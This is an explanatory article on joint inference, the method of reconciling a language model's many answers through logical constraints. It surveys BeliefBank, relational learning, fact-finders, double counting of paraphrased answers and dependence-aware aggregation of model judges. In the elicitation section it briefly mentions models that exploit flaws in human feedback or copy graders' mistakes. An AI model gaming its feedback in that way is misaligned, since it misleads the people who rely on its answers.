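# Joint inference over a model's many answers as a way to draw out what it knows

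## What it means to infer many answers jointly

Joint inference is a way of getting better answers from a language model by considering many of its answers together. Someone asks the model a batch of related questions, treats each reply as noisy evidence, and picks the set of answers that best fits both the replies and the logical relations among the questions. The method addresses language models' tendency to contradict themselves. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answers yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?", yes to "Does a bird have feet?" and no to "Does a sparrow have feet?". If the second answer covers every bird, the three answers cannot all be true.

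Anyone who has seen a sparrow knows which answer to reject, but the choice is harder when nobody can check. Suppose the three answers are about a new compound: it belongs to a certain chemical class, every member of that class blocks a certain enzyme, and the compound does not block it. A chemist who cannot run the test knows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. The chemist could trust the answers to which the model gave the highest probability, or ask more questions about the compound, the class and the enzyme and see which of the three answers fits worst with the rest. Joint inference uses both the model's probabilities and the fit between its answers.

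Newer models still answer inconsistently. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each one four ways, using devices such as double negation. In runs from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. The best model in the comparison, o4-mini, got all five right for 96.9%.

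### Terms

A judgment is a model's answer to one question, usually "true" or "false" for a statement. Its confidence is the probability the model gives to that judgment, however that probability is measured. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) store each statement with its judgment and confidence, so ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9) records a judgment of "true" with confidence 0.9. They call this triple a belief, reasoning that a system appears to believe a statement when its answers are consistent with it. "Judgment" is a more modest term because it leaves open whether a model that contradicts itself believes anything definite.

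A constraint is a rule about which combinations of judgments can, or probably can, be true together. The test suite in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) covers the common kinds: implication (every dog is an animal), transitivity (if a relation holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C), negation (a statement and its denial cannot both be true) and mutual exclusion (nothing is both a bird and a fish).

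A hard constraint may never be broken, while a soft constraint may be broken with a penalty. Mitchell and colleagues impose a hard constraint when they require exactly one answer to each question from a list of candidates. Much general knowledge has to be expressed as soft constraints because it has exceptions. For example, Kassner and colleagues include a rule that a dog should have a tail, with a penalty of 0.8 if the chosen answers include a dog without one. Even their rule that birds are not fish is soft, though its penalty is higher, at 1.0.

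In a constraint graph, each judgment is a point and each constraint is a link, so the graph shows which answers bear on each other. "A poodle is a dog" is linked to "a poodle has a tail" and "a poodle is a bird", and through them to the model's other answers about tails and birds. A link can also join more than two points, as the rule about the sparrow does.

Joint inference means choosing all the answers at once, weighing the confidence of each judgment against the constraints. For example, with invented numbers, suppose a model gives 0.95 to "a sparrow is a bird", 0.90 to "birds have feet" and 0.60 to its denial that a sparrow has feet. In a scheme like that of Kassner and colleagues, overriding a judgment adds a penalty equal to its confidence, and breaking a constraint adds the constraint's own penalty, here 0.80. Keeping all three answers then gives a penalty of 0.80. Overriding the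 first gives 0.95, the second 0.90 and the third 0.60, so the choice with the lowest penalty is to accept that sparrows have feet.

The outcome depends on the numbers. If the model's confidence in its denial were 0.97, leaving the contradiction in place would carry the smallest penalty, 0.80. If the rule were also hard, the contradiction could not stand, and the smallest penalty would be 0.90, for giving up "birds have feet", although it is true.

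That last outcome is a consistent set, a set of answers that breaks none of the stated constraints, whether or not the answers are true. Its three answers are that a sparrow is a bird, that birds do not have feet, and that a sparrow does not have feet. The last two are false.

Sets can also be more or less consistent. Kassner and colleagues take the "if … then" rules whose condition the set accepts, and find the fraction τ of these whose conclusion the set rejects. Consistency is 1 − τ, so a set that accepts the conditions of 200 rules and rejects the conclusions of 30 has a consistency of 0.85. This measure does not depend on whether the answers are true. Gu and Chen use the word more strictly, and count a group of reworded questions as consistent only when every answer in it matches the answer key. Five compatible wrong answers would therefore fail their test, even though Kassner and colleagues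 would count them as consistent.

### Joint inference and majority voting

In work on language models, "self-consistency" most often refers to a voting method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They ask a model the same question many times, let it write out its reasoning afresh each time, and keep the most frequent final answer. Their intuition is that different correct lines of reasoning arrive at the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. Joint inference instead compares a model's answers to different questions.

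*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 judged both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero" to be true. If the model returns "true" for the first statement every time, a vote over those answers is unanimous and wrong, and asking again won't reveal the error. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the answers to the two statements.

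Voting therefore depends on errors that vary from one sample to the next. But a model can give the same wrong answer on every sample, as Althoubi (2026) points out in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi compared each model with its reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two independently drawn wrong answers more likely to match. It also made wrong answers rarer, and the two effects on voting's overall accuracy roughly cancelled, so the result is not an argument against voting in general. Still, agreement among samples is weak evidence on questions where the model keeps making the same error.

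A model can answer a question correctly every time it is asked and still change its answer when given misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context to the prompt. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In further tests on facts where all samples agreed, the model was more likely to keep its answer if it also did well on related facts, such as prerequisites and implications. Their score for the related facts counts correct answers, so it needs an answer key and would not help the chemist. But the result suggests that answers to related questions provide information that repeating the original question does not.

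Voting and joint inference can work together. The share of samples that agree on an answer can serve as the confidence in that judgment, and joint inference can then weigh that judgment against the others. Voting has an advantage when a judgment has no links in the constraint graph, since joint inference can't improve it.

### Elicitation

The purpose of joint inference is elicitation, which means getting a model to state or use what it already knows. It adds no new facts about the world to the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that a model trained only to predict text already has rich representations of concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness. On this view, a model that answers a question wrongly may still have the relevant knowledge, which the question failed to bring out.

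The usual way to draw out what a model knows relies on people to write example answers or say which of two answers is better. This works as long as people can tell which answers are right. On harder tasks, Wen and colleagues warn, a model may learn to copy the mistakes in people's examples or exploit flaws in their feedback. The risk grows as models take on work beyond their graders' ability, because the graders' errors then help determine what counts as a good answer.

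Constraints offer a way around this, because it is often easier to see that two answers conflict than to see which is right. A person who cannot solve a math problem can still see that two different final answers cannot both be correct. Someone who cannot tell which of two long reports is better still knows that the two cannot each be better than the other. Wen and colleagues use constraints as simple as these. The person specifies how the questions relate, and the model answers them.

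However, elicitation can only draw out knowledge the model already has. If training gave the model no understanding of the compound and its enzyme, a joint set of answers about them can be consistent but useless.

### Why consistency might track truth, and why it might not

Joint inference may help draw out what a model knows because true statements never contradict one another. If the constraints are correct, a contradiction proves that at least one answer is false, and a false answer may conflict with many true ones. Kassner and colleagues describe a model that judged a pine to be both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have created further conflicts, for instance with the model's judgment that a pine is a tree. Rejecting "vertebrate" caused less conflict and was also correct. In favourable cases like this one, the model's other answers support the true answer and not the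 false one.

A set of answers can be consistent and still be wrong. Three true-or-false statements allow eight combinations of answers, and the rule about the sparrow excludes just one of them. Only one of the remaining seven is entirely correct. With 20 statements there are 1,048,576 combinations and still only one that is entirely correct, so the constraints and confidences must separate it from over a million others. Answering "false" to every statement satisfies every rule of the form "if this is true, so is that", and so do many false accounts of the world whose parts support each other.

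People can also be consistent but wrong. When Wen and colleagues had five annotators guess which of two blog posts a man had written, their labels were perfectly consistent but 60% accurate on the test pairs, where chance is 50%. The framework in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) improves consistency under explicit logical constraints, but it does not guarantee that the underlying judgments are correct.

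Whether joint inference makes answers more truthful or only more consistent therefore depends largely on how a model's errors are related. Isolated errors among correct answers are easier to correct. Errors with a common source, such as a popular misconception repeated throughout the training text, can be consistent with each other and outweigh the correct answers.

### History

The idea of predicting related things together is older than language models. Statistical relational learning, the branch of machine learning that predicts the properties of linked things under uncertainty, began to develop in the late 1990s. *Why Collective Inference Improves Relational Classification* (Jensen, Neville and Gallagher, 2004) describes classifying a set of hyperlinked documents all at once, or judging together whether a group of related financial transactions is legitimate. This is called collective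 inference, and *Why Stacked Models Perform Effective Collective Classification* (Fast and Jensen, 2008) explains that it uses the inference about one label to influence the inferences about related labels. In 2013 Pujara and colleagues applied the approach to noisy facts extracted for a knowledge base. Kassner and colleagues saw a close analogy between that problem and the noisy answers of a language model, and in 2021 they connected a constraint solver to a language model, to their knowledge for the first time. A year later Jung and colleagues solved for the truth of a model's own explanations along with its answer, and Mitchell and colleagues replaced the handwritten constraints with a second model's estimates. In 2025 Wen and colleagues relied mainly on the model itself, searching for labels that it could predict from one another and keeping only a few simple constraints. *Structured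 Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) continues in that direction. In one of its examples, a model's answers about Polaris and the North Star may become consistent because the model has learned that both names refer to the same star, without anyone writing that down as a rule.

### The steps of the task

1. Choose questions that bear on one another, so that a wrong answer has something to clash with.
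2. Put them to the model and record a judgment and a confidence for each.
3. Settle the constraints. A person can write them, a second model can estimate them, or the first model can judge for itself which answers go together. Explicit constraints also need a decision on which are hard and what it costs to break the others.
4. Solve for the set of answers that best fits the confidences and the constraints together.
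5. Trace what each changed answer did to its neighbours, because a wrong answer that survives can pull right ones over to its side.
6. Test the result against something outside the set. This calls for anchors, which are judgments whose truth someone has established independently and either holds fixed from the start or keeps back for the check.

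## What relational learning found when related predictions were made together

Long before anyone applied joint inference to language models, researchers in statistical relational learning tried it on web pages, patents and proteins. They had correct labels for these items, so they could measure whether predicting linked items together improved accuracy. It often did, sometimes by a wide margin, but in some experiments information about linked items made the predictions worse.

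An early study of linked documents found that using links could either help or hurt classification. Chakrabarti, Dom and Indyk (1998), in *Enhanced hypertext categorization using hyperlinks*, sorted US patents by topic. A classifier that used only each patent's own words got 36% of the patents wrong, and adding the words of linked patents raised the error to 38%. A classifier that used the topics of linked documents, estimating any that were unknown, lowered the error to 21%. Jensen and colleagues cite a larger drop from the same work, from 68% to 21%. They also cite its explanation that links hurt in one case because the extra features added too much noise for the signal they carried.

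This pattern is puzzling because a program has to work out an unknown topic from the same words that did harm when it used them directly. Experiments that Jensen and colleagues ran in 2004 explain it.

### Five models of the same genes

The real data covered 1,243 yeast genes and 1,734 interactions among the associated proteins. The task was to predict each gene's location in the cell, out of 15 possible locations. The models had 13 yes-or-no attributes describing each gene's function. Both location and function show autocorrelation in these data, meaning that linked genes tend to have related values. The default error rate was 0.57.

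Jensen and colleagues compared five models, which differ only in what they take from a gene's neighbours:

| Model | Inputs for each gene | Number of inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Its own functions | 13 | 0.446 |
| One-link | Its own functions and those of genes one link away | 26 | 0.439 |
| Two-link | Its own functions and those of genes up to two links away | 39 | 0.455 |
| Collective | Its own functions and the locations of genes one link away | 14 | 0.306 |
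| Combined | Its own functions, and both the functions and the locations of genes one link away | 27 | 0.337 |

The collective model adds one input to the intrinsic model, the neighbours' locations, and this reduces the error by almost a third. Those locations may also be unknown, so the program starts with a guess for every unknown location. It then goes through the genes repeatedly, choosing each gene's location based on the current guesses for its neighbours. Jensen and colleagues used 250 rounds.

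Some of the improvement came from neighbours' true locations rather than from guesses about them. In the run that gave an error of 0.306, the program had the true locations of 90% of the genes and predicted only the rest. Jensen and colleagues then hid more of the true locations. With half of them available, the error was 0.296, which is not significantly different, and with 10% available it rose to 0.360. The intrinsic model's error was 0.446, so about three fifths of the gain remained when nearly all the neighbours' locations were guesses.

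### Why a neighbour's label helps more than its attributes

In the table, the two-link model had the most inputs and the highest error. The combined model had everything the collective model had, plus 13 more inputs, and did worse. Having more information therefore can't explain why the collective model did best.

Jensen and colleagues explain the result by splitting a model's error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is systematic error, which arises, for instance, when a model is too simple to represent the true pattern. Variance is the error that comes from estimating the model's parameters from one limited sample, since a different sample would have given different predictions. Noise is the error that remains even for a perfect model. Extra inputs can reduce bias, but each one adds parameters to estimate from the same data, which tends to increase variance.

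To measure the two parts, they simulated data on a square grid, where each object links to the four beside it and has a label of 0 or 1. The number of possible label patterns grows quickly with distance. The labels of the four immediate neighbours can combine in only 16 ways, but an object has 12 others within two links, and those 12 labels plus its own can combine in 8,192 ways. A training set of a few hundred objects contains few examples of any one of these larger combinations.

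A model limited to immediate neighbours can use distant information if it predicts all the labels together. Suppose A links to B, and B links to C. C's attributes affect the prediction for C, which affects the prediction for B, which affects the prediction for A. B's predicted label therefore summarises evidence from B and everything beyond it, and A's model needs parameters for only one more input. This greatly reduces bias when neighbours' labels are informative, and it hardly increases variance.

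The simulations supported this even when Jensen and colleagues generated the data from a two-link model, which made the collective model strictly the wrong description. With small training sets, the collective model still had lower error than the one-link and two-link models. The one-link model did better only at about 3,000 training objects, and the two-link model needed even more data. Adding attributes unrelated to the label sharply increased the two-link model's error but barely changed the collective model's.

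That also helps explain the patent results. A document has hundreds or thousands of different words, and adding its neighbours' words gives a classifier many more weak inputs. A neighbour's topic condenses that neighbour's words into one input.

### When the gain is large

Joint prediction helped most when autocorrelation was strong. Jensen and colleagues varied autocorrelation from almost none (0.01) to almost perfect (0.98), and every model except the intrinsic one improved greatly as it rose. With no autocorrelation, the collective model was about as accurate as the intrinsic one. That result depends on training data, because the model could learn from labelled examples how far linked objects agree, and could learn to give the links no weight.

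The collective model's lead over the two-link model was also largest when each object's own attribute was least informative about its label. When an object's attributes are enough to determine its label, its neighbours add little information. If the attributes carried no information at all, only the collective model could do better than chance, by passing known labels along the links.

Known labels give joint inference something reliable to work from, but they also make it less necessary. Jensen and colleagues compared full joint inference with a version that stopped after one round, and found that the full procedure's advantage shrank as the share of known labels grew. When most neighbours' labels are known, one round achieves nearly all of the gain. They report that Macskassy and Provost had found the same pattern in 2003, and that a model using only neighbours' labels can do very well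 when only a small fraction of the labels are known.

### Cleaning facts that a program read from the web

The yeast researchers took each gene's functions as given, but a language model's answers are claims, some of which are false and contradict others. The closest precedent is work on programs that extract facts from web pages, because these programs produce large numbers of claims with similar faults.

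In *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009) trained extractors for categories, such as "athlete" and "team", together with extractors for relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. Each kind of extractor can then be checked against the other. If a program extracts the claim that X plays for Y, then X should be an athlete and Y a team. If the extractors disagree about this, one of them has made a mistake. An ontology lists the categories and relations and gives such rules for how they may combine.

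The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) applied this idea on a large scale. In each round, it extracts candidate facts from web pages. It adds the high-confidence candidates to its knowledge base unless they conflict, under the ontology, with facts already there. NELL's design also calls for components that make unrelated errors. If two extractors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time.

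NELL's rule for accepting facts favors those it accepted earlier. Pujara, Miao and colleagues instead weighed all the candidates together in *Knowledge Graph Identification* (2013). In one of their examples, NELL had labelled Kyrgyzstan both a country and a bird. The ontology makes these labels mutually exclusive but doesn't determine which one to drop. NELL had also assigned high confidence to the claim that Bishkek is the capital of the "Kyrgyz Republic", and the ontology allows only countries to have capitals. Once the program treats "Kyrgyz Republic" and "Kyrgyzstan" as names for the same place, the evidence about Bishkek favors the country label over the bird label.

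The method, called probabilistic soft logic, gives each claim a truth value between 0 and 1 and searches for the values that best satisfy a set of weighted rules. Pujara and colleagues first tested it on a music database to which they had added errors, so that they knew the right answers. They measured precision (the share of accepted facts that are true), recall (the share of true facts that the program accepts) and F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are. Using the confidences alone gave an F1 of 0.634. Adding rules for matching names raised it to 0.703, adding the ontology's rules instead raised it to 0.743, and adding both raised it to 0.823. The test was easy because they introduced the errors at random and gave inconsistent facts an average confidence of about 0.3, against 0.7 for the original facts.

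NELL's own errors were a harder test. The data held 1.2 million candidate labels, 100,000 candidate relations and tens of thousands of ontological rules, and Pujara and colleagues scored the results against a set of facts that people had labelled by hand:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractors' confidence alone | 0.781 | 0.881 | 0.828 |
| NELL's own rule for accepting facts | 0.801 | 0.580 | 0.673 |
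| Joint inference without the ontology | 0.813 | 0.839 | 0.826 |
| Joint inference with the ontology | 0.777 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| Joint inference over the whole graph | 0.709 | 0.929 | 0.804 |

Joint inference with the ontology scored 0.025 higher in F1 than the extractors' confidences alone, entirely because of higher recall. The rules recovered true facts that the extractors had scored too low. Precision was slightly lower than with confidence alone, so accepted facts were no more likely to be true. The balance between precision and recall depends on the cut-off for accepting a fact, which Pujara and colleagues set to maximize F1. A stricter cut-off would have given a smaller, more accurate set.

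The last row is more worrying, because F1 fell below the figure for confidence alone when the program considered the whole graph, with 4.9 million facts in the result. In the other joint runs, the program considered only the facts close to those in the test set, which left out many facts that could have contradicted them. Pujara and colleagues suggest that the rule weights may be the cause, because the program had learned them in the smaller setting, where the weight on mutual exclusion dropped significantly. If so, that setting had too few contradictions for the program to learn how much that rule mattered.

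A related experiment shows that a set of facts can satisfy an ontology and still contain errors. In *Large-Scale Knowledge Graph Identification using PSL* (2013), the same researchers made the ontology's rules hard constraints on a later batch of NELL's output. Among the top 1% of facts by truth value, 96% were correct, compared with 74% among the top 25%. The truth values were therefore still useful for ranking facts by reliability.

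Researchers still have few good tests of how much such rules contribute. Diliso, Barile and colleagues (2026), in *Return of the Schema*, point out that the datasets used to test graph-cleaning methods typically keep individual facts but very little of the ontology, even when the source has one.

### When most sources are wrong

Other researchers worked on fact-finders, which are programs that take people's conflicting claims, gathered from many sources, and estimate which are true. They repeatedly score each source by how credible its claims are, and each claim by how trusted its sources are. Pasternack and Roth (2010), in *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)*, added a step after each round that changes the credibility scores as little as possible to make them fit a set of rules and known facts.

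One experiment used 44,761 claims about city populations from Wikipedia, with 308 census figures to check the results. Simple voting was right 81.49% of the time, and the best fact-finding algorithm was right 87.99% of the time. Telling the program which city was larger in 2,500 pairs raised the best score to 89.94%, and doing so for 10,000 pairs raised it to 90.91%.

A less reliable rule can help or hurt accuracy, depending on how much its mistakes affect other estimates. Pasternack and Roth gave their program the rule that cities always grow, which is often untrue. Applying it in every round lowered the best fact-finder's accuracy from 87.99% to 85.39%, because the mistakes fed back into the program's estimates of how trustworthy the sources were. Accuracy rose to 89.29% when the program applied the rule only once, at the end.

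Constraints also help only when there are related claims for them to connect. For biographies, Pasternack and Roth used rules that nobody would dispute, such as that people do not die before they are born and that spouses' lifetimes overlap. The rules hardly changed accuracy, which stayed at about 90%. Wikipedia had plenty of birth dates, but relatively few of the people also had claims about parents, children or spouses, so most of the dates had nothing to conflict with. In a simulation with many claims about each city, by contrast, a rule limiting population change to 8% a year raised the accuracy of simple voting from 73.45% to 88.31%. The false figures in that simulation ranged from half the true population to one and a half times it. Pasternack and Roth note that the benefit would shrink if false figures were closer to the truth, because they would break the rule less often.

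Pasternack and Roth's last experiment bears most directly on whether joint inference finds truth or only consistency. They asked the program to find the British spellings of 694 words, using texts in which American spellings predominated. One of their fact-finders, PooledInvestment, got 9.65% right on its own. They then added the rule that related words share a spelling, so that "colour" goes with "colourful". Accuracy fell to 6.2%, because the rule made the program better at finding the American spellings that most of the writers used. When they instead gave the program the correct British spellings of 100 other words, without the rule, accuracy was 8.86%. With both the rule and the 100 words, accuracy rose to 80.68%.

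"Correct" here means only what a British reader wants, since American spellings are not false, but the arithmetic would be the same for a popular misconception. The rule spread whichever answer had more support. The 100 anchor words changed which answer that was, and neither the rule nor the anchors helped without the other.

Fact-finders have a further weakness when sources are not independent. TruthFinder, for example, treats a source's trustworthiness as its chance of being right, and multiplies the sources' chances of being wrong to get the chance that their shared claim is false. Three sources with a trustworthiness of 0.7 therefore give a claim a score of 1 − 0.3³, or 0.973. If two of them copied from the third, the score should be only 0.7. Pasternack and Roth (2013), in *Latent Credibility Analysis*, mention a fact-finder that tries to detect copying and give more credit to independent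 sources, which matters for material such as blog posts that often derive from one another.

### When the links have to come from text

In all these projects, someone supplied the rules in a form that a program could apply directly. Khot, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2015), in *Markov Logic Networks for Natural Language Question Answering*, tried to extract rules from ordinary sentences. They turned each answer option in multiple-choice science questions from a New York State exam for ten-year-olds into a true-or-false statement. They drew their rules from about 47,000 sentences in study guides and on the web, and combined them using Markov logic, which can treat logical rules as soft constraints with weights.

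Wording was the main obstacle. A program should be able to use the sentence "Growing thicker fur in winter helps some animals to stay warm" to work out why a fox grows thick fur as the season changes. But the question doesn't mention winter, so the rule doesn't apply if read strictly. The program also has to recognize that a fox is one of "some animals" and that "keep warm" means "stay warm".

Khot and colleagues built three versions. The first used the extracted rules unchanged and scored 33.6% on 108 four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. The second treated each rule as a description of typical objects and merged phrases with similar meanings, and scored 34.5%. The third, Praline, matched words and phrases loosely and gave the researchers more control over how one statement could support another. It scored 48.8%, or 50.3% when it could chain two rules together. A simple method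 that counted shared words scored around 55%.

Praline scored much higher when it controlled the direction of support. Two of the extracted rules were that living things depend on the sun and that the sun is a source of energy for living things. Two such statements can raise each other's probability without outside evidence for either, so Khot and colleagues banned circular support. On a separate set of 68 questions, with two rules in a chain, lifting the ban lowered the score from 52.7% to 30.9%.

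They suspect that a more flexible relational model is also more easily misled by noisy inputs. They had set the rule weights by hand and thought learning them might help, but the exam data showed only which final answer was correct, not which intermediate steps were.

### What carries over to a language model

The explanation from Jensen and colleagues carries over fairly well. An answer to a related question can condense much of what a model has learned into one judgment, much as a predicted topic condenses the words of a patent. The explanation also suggests that using related answers will help little on questions where the model is nearly certain and nearly always right, but may help where it is uncertain and the related questions are easier.

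The relational learners had training labels, which a person questioning a language model usually lacks. The yeast model could learn from more than a thousand genes how strongly the labels of linked genes agree, and so how much weight to give a neighbour. Someone who writes constraints for answers that nobody can check has to choose those weights in some other way, and bad weights can do as much harm as a false rule such as "cities always grow".

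The relational learning studies also had links they could observe, such as the hyperlinks on web pages and the protein interactions listed in the yeast data. For a language model's answers, a person has to supply the links or a model has to infer them from the statements. Today's models are far better than the tools of 2015 at recognizing that "keep warm" means "stay warm", so the brittleness that held back Khot and colleagues is less of a problem. But a link can still be wrong, and joint inference will use it anyway.

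Another difference is whether the errors are independent. In one of the two kinds of grid simulation, the computer fixed the labels first and then drew each object's attribute separately. A misleading attribute on one object therefore did not make one on the next more likely, and information from the object's neighbours could usually correct the error. NELL's designers sought the same independence by combining different kinds of extractor. A language model's answers all come from one network and one body of training text, so their errors can share a source. Such errors are more like the American spellings than the random errors in the music database, and adding constraints may strengthen them unless some of the linked answers are anchors.

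## Choosing the questions, the confidences and the constraints

Whether shared errors outvote correct answers depends partly on how someone builds the constraint graph.

### Which questions to ask

One way to find questions whose answers could conflict with a doubtful answer is to work out what would follow if the doubtful statement were true, and if it were false. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues used a version of this test to choose which earlier answers to show the model again. For "Is a poodle an animal?", the strongest candidates were "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", because both would conflict with a "no".

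BeliefBank found these clashes using a list of rules. Without such a list, the model can generate the questions itself. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called REFLEX, which prompts the model for statements that would together establish each possible answer to a multiple-choice question. To support "giraffes give live birth", the model generated "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". REFLEX asks the model whether each statement is true, then looks for further statements that would support it or its denial. The resulting graph averages over 350 nodes per question.

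It helps to look for reasons supporting every candidate answer and every denial, because reasons sought only for the model's first answer would probably agree with it whether or not it was right.

The questions should also draw on different kinds of knowledge. The chemist from the first section could ask about the compound's class, its shape and its effects on cells, all of which bear on whether it blocks the enzyme. If every question depends on the class, a model that is wrong about the class can get all the answers wrong.

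Even a large graph can omit a crucial question. One test question for REFLEX offered the liver, a lung and a kidney as options for what a human cannot survive losing. REFLEX chose a lung because its graph did not include the fact that a person with two lungs can live without one.

### Why paraphrases mislead

Rewording a question is the easiest way to get more answers, but it adds little evidence and can make the result worse. Suppose a model has one false belief, and someone asks about it in three wordings. The model gives the false answer each time with a confidence of 0.7, while a conflicting correct judgment has a confidence of 0.9.

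Independent pieces of evidence add up on the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A confidence of 0.7 corresponds to 0.85 on this scale, and 0.9 to 2.20. Three paraphrases of a false belief, each with confidence 0.7, therefore total 2.54 and outweigh a correct judgment with confidence 0.9, giving the false belief a probability of 59%. If the three answers express one belief, they should count once, and the probability is 21%.

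Existing methods can make this error. Mitchell and colleagues multiply the odds, p / (1 − p), of the answers they accept, which is equivalent to adding log-odds. In the 2021 BeliefBank system, two paraphrases are enough to outweigh a correct judgment, because the penalty for overriding both paraphrases is 1.4 and the penalty for overriding the correct judgment is only 0.9. Adding a constraint that the paraphrases must agree does not help, because they are then accepted or rejected together but each still adds its own weight.

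A repeated answer adds less information the more closely its errors follow those of the first. If k estimates have normally distributed errors with the same variance and a correlation of ρ, they are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent estimates, a formula that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.91 between the errors of two draws from the same small model on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. At that level, three draws are worth 1.06 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.10.

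These figures are only a rough guide to true-or-false paraphrases. A new wording can change an answer in ways that a second draw would not, and a few questions with extreme answers may inflate the correlation. Still, if three paraphrases were worth 1.06 answers, they would add about 0.90 in log-odds, far less than the correct judgment's 2.20. Asking a different model adds more new information, since the correlation between models was about 0.59. But models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

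One remedy is to count each source only once, but this can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues built artificial problems in which two sources each gave three reports, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. Because they had set the probabilities, they could calculate exactly what three agreeing reports from one source were worth. The three were worth 3.00 independent reports when their errors were independent, 1.70 and 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and 1.00 when the reports were copies.

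They then told language models to count only the first report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems where the errors were independent, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's probabilities worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. Close paraphrases of a question are more like copies, so it is reasonable to merge them into one judgment with their average confidence. Questions that only share a topic should stay separate.

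### Modelling the dependence between judges

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for judges, models that grade or classify the same set of items. Like TruthFinder, the usual methods weight each judge's vote by its estimated reliability and assume that the judges' errors are independent given the correct label.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop this assumption. They use the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the correct label, is proportional to

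exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ reflects judge j's own tendency to vote "yes". The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive when judges j and k vote "yes" together more often than their separate tendencies would predict. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with parameters that allow for the dependence. If they differ, the rule also has to consider which pairs of judges voted "yes" together.

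In the paper's worked example, judges 1 and 3 tend to agree with each other, while judge 2 tends to differ from both. On one item, judge 1 votes "no" and the others vote "yes". A method that assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 0.968, even though it has the correct error rates for each judge. The true probability is 0.038, because judges 2 and 3 rarely agree against judge 1, and they do so about 25 times as often when the correct label is "no" as when it is "yes".

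The researchers also tested the method with ten judges from four developers. It learned the couplings from the votes alone, without an answer key. The table gives the share of items each method labelled correctly:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
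| Is a comment toxic? | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.780 | 0.792 |
| Is a summary accurate? | 0.561 | 0.737 | 0.806 | 0.801 |

The strongest coupling on all three tasks was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from the same company. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes the judges are independent can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges vote, even if each is better than chance, because the judges sometimes all tend toward the wrong answer together.

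*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for the causes of shared error. If many judges prefer long answers, for example, an average of their scores will partly measure length. CARE examines how the judges' scores vary together and separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. It treats one factor as true quality and the others as biases. On a set of peer reviews, one supposed bias had a correlation of 0.49 with the length of the review.

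CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets tested, and on one of them its error was 26.8% lower than that of majority voting. One of its two versions was also the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets. The choice of version matters, because on one dataset one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, which is below the 62.6% for a simple majority vote.

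CARE normally assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality. That assumption would fail in a case like the American spellings, where the strongest influence on the sources favoured the unwanted answer. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items as anchors.

Neither method transfers directly to a constraint graph. Both estimate dependence from the same judges' votes on many items, and the Ising tests used 1,000 to 3,000 items for training. In a constraint graph, each statement usually appears only once. One possible adaptation is to treat wordings as judges, by asking the model the same five forms of a question about a thousand compounds and estimating which forms tend to fail together.

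### Reading the model's confidence

The worked example used the confidences of 0.7 and 0.9 as given. That is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. If an answer's confidence should be 0.80 but is 0.99, the answer counts for 4.60 instead of 1.39 on the log-odds scale.

One common measure of confidence quality is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Another is AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Joint inference needs confidences that are both well calibrated and well ranked. Their ranking helps determine which of two conflicting answers to reject, and their sizes determine whether several low-confidence answers can outweigh a high-confidence one.

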